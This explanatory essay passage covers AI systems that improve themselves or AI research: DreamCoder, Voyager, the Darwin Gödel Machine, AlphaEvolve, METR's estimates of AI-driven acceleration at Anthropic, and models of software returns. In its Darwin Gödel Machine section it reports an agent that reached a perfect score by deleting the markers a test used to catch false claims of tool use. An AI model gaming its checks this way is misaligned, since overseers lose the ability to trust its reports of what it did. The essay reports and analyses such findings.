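DreamCoder caches what it learns in a library, and later entries use earlier ones. It learned to pick out the largest number in a list, used that to find the second or third largest, and then used that to sort the whole list. The sorting program is so long when written in the operations DreamCoder started with that a blind search would have taken far longer than the age of the universe to find it. DreamCoder solved about 4 per cent of a set of text-editing problems before learning and about 80 per cent afterwards.

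Voyager, a system that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, built a library of skills for the computer game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 wrote a short program, for example to make a pickaxe, and Voyager ran it in the game. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and tried again. Once GPT-4 judged the task done, Voyager stored the program with a description so that later programs could call on it. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier systems and obtained some kinds of tool up to 15 times faster. Its progress levelled off when the researchers removed the library.

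Voyager became more capable with the help of its library, but GPT-4 itself learned nothing, and deleting the library would have put the model back where it started. In both systems, people had also designed a fixed procedure for adding to the library, so the programs could collect better tools but couldn't improve how they collected them.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

An AI agent is a language model plus ordinary software that lets it act, for instance by opening files and running commands. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that edits this part of itself. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a machine that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

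It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and so do those with few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own failures on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions attempt 200 in all.

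After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in a separate run. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a way to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Newer models score far higher without this help, so the comparisons are more informative than the scores themselves.

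The most useful comparison for studying bootstrapping is with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its agents improved at first but the gains soon tapered off, while progress continued when improved agents made the changes. This is fairly direct evidence that each improvement helped produce the next, an effect Engelbart had hoped for but never measured.

In another comparison, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version. It did worse because one bad change harmed every later version. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

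The changes also helped other models. The agents had developed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the original agent. A model from another company improved less, from 23 to 33 per cent.

The model inside the agent never changed, though, and neither did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The method relies on the assumption that solving programming tasks and improving an agent take the same skill. An agent can also learn to score well on a test without doing the task. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

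Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it has improved in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is closer to what bootstrapping requires, since an agent can be good at programming tasks but poor at producing better agents. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, which is a simple kind of social learning.

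### A small saving in training the next model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than its own. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator, which is code that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct versions go into a database that the next round starts from. Ashby described much the same arrangement in 1956, except that his machine produced candidates at random.

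Those language models belong to Google's Gemini family. One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a routine that Google uses to multiply large tables of numbers when training Gemini. In their 2025 paper on the system, Alexander Novikov and colleagues report that the routine became 23 per cent faster on average and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

The two figures show how small a part of the training the routine was. At 23 per cent more speed, it takes 1/1.23 of its former time, which saves 18.7 per cent. If *p* is the share of training time that the routine used to take, then

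*p* × 0.187 = 0.01, so *p* is about 0.053.

Under Amdahl's law, even making the routine instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the training time, and training is only part of developing a model.

Training Gemini is so expensive that a saving of 1 per cent is still worthwhile. Novikov and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken engineers months. The time saved may matter more than the 1 per cent, because the engineers could spend it on something else.

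But people still have a lot to do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their problems before it produced valid solutions, because they discovered hidden requirements only when they saw the results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers typically had to start with a short run, find out why the results were worse on fresh data than on the data AlphaEvolve had optimised for, and fix the set-up before a longer run.

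### How much AI contributes to AI research

Researchers can easily time one routine before and after a change, but they can't run a whole laboratory twice, once with AI and once without, so the figures for AI research as a whole are less direct.

The AI company Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Infobae (October 2026), in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures don't measure how useful the code was or how much work the engineers put into directing and checking it.

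In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is more relevant than a measure of coding alone, because research involves more than writing code. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It also doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished.

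Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

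If faster coding alone had doubled the speed of progress, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had been at least half of the work. That is possible, but a doubling is still far less than the 45-fold increase in code.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Surveying Anthropic's staff can't replace the redacted evidence. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey was little use as evidence, partly because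 it was small and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

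The tasks behind these figures are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and the figures describe tasks that models fail half the time. Models do worse when a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers.

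Epoch AI, a research group, has also given models tasks from its own work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), it reports that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 per cent when staff graded the work against that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. The test covers only one organisation's work, and it does not measure how much time an employee could save by starting from a model's imperfect draft.

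The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most important weakness for bootstrapping, which depends on recognising improvements. It matters less for a faster routine, which can be timed, than for a new direction of research.

### Whether better software is enough

AI companies improve their models with more chips and with better software, meaning methods that achieve more with the same chips. Making new chips takes years and requires large factories, but a better method can spread within days. This has led to a dispute about whether AI systems that did all the research could keep speeding up progress through software alone.

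Let *E* be all the research effort so far, and let *S* be how much work the software gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Suppose each doubling of *E* brings *m* doublings of *S*, so that

*S* = *E*^*m*.

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Effort then accumulates at a speed proportional to *S*. Putting the two together gives

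d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(2 − 1/*m*).

So the returns exponent *r* is 2 − 1/*m*, and it is above 1 exactly when *m* is. (Researchers in this debate often use the letter *r* for *m* itself.)

| Doublings of software per doubling of effort (*m*) | Returns exponent (*r*) | Time each doubling takes compared with the one before |
|--|--|--|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.2 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | The same |
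| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times as long |

The first and last rows are the ends of the range that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought considered plausible in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought it somewhat more likely than not that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated *m* for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Their estimates for other software were some above 1 and some below.

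When *m* is just above 1, progress at first speeds up less than the word "explosion" suggests. If *m* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 24 months, compared with 30 at a steady pace. If *m* is 3.6, they take about 14 months.

All these estimates may overstate how much of the progress came from people, because researchers also used more and more computing power in their experiments over those years. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the past suggests.

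How much a laboratory gains from extra AI research labour depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily stand in for another. Suppose a laboratory relies equally on researchers and the chips that run their experiments, and AI gives it 100 times as much research labour with the same number of chips. Its output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, but less than doubles if the elasticity is 0.5.

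In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from four AI companies' spending over the previous decade, and got conflicting results. When they counted all research compute equally, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means compute would hardly be a bottleneck. When they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, it was about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute. There are too few data to decide between the two results, and the second assumption is hard to test from outside a company. Some methods seem to help only at large scale, while others already work on small models.

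METR's assessment has since provided new evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if compute were already a strict bottleneck, extra AI labour couldn't have sped up Anthropic's progress much. Progress roughly doubled even though compute wasn't growing any faster, which counts against a strict bottleneck so far. But Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and thinks it "could go either way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says that by simple extrapolation, full self-improvement is less than a year away.

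If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, Davidson's inference is sound but limited, because Anthropic's supply of computing power was still growing at its usual rate during that time. The doubling is therefore evidence that more labour helps when compute is also growing, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without lasting acceleration.

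METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Some people in the industry want to slow the loop whatever *m* turns out to be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, the wait would make each round take longer without changing how much one round adds to the next.
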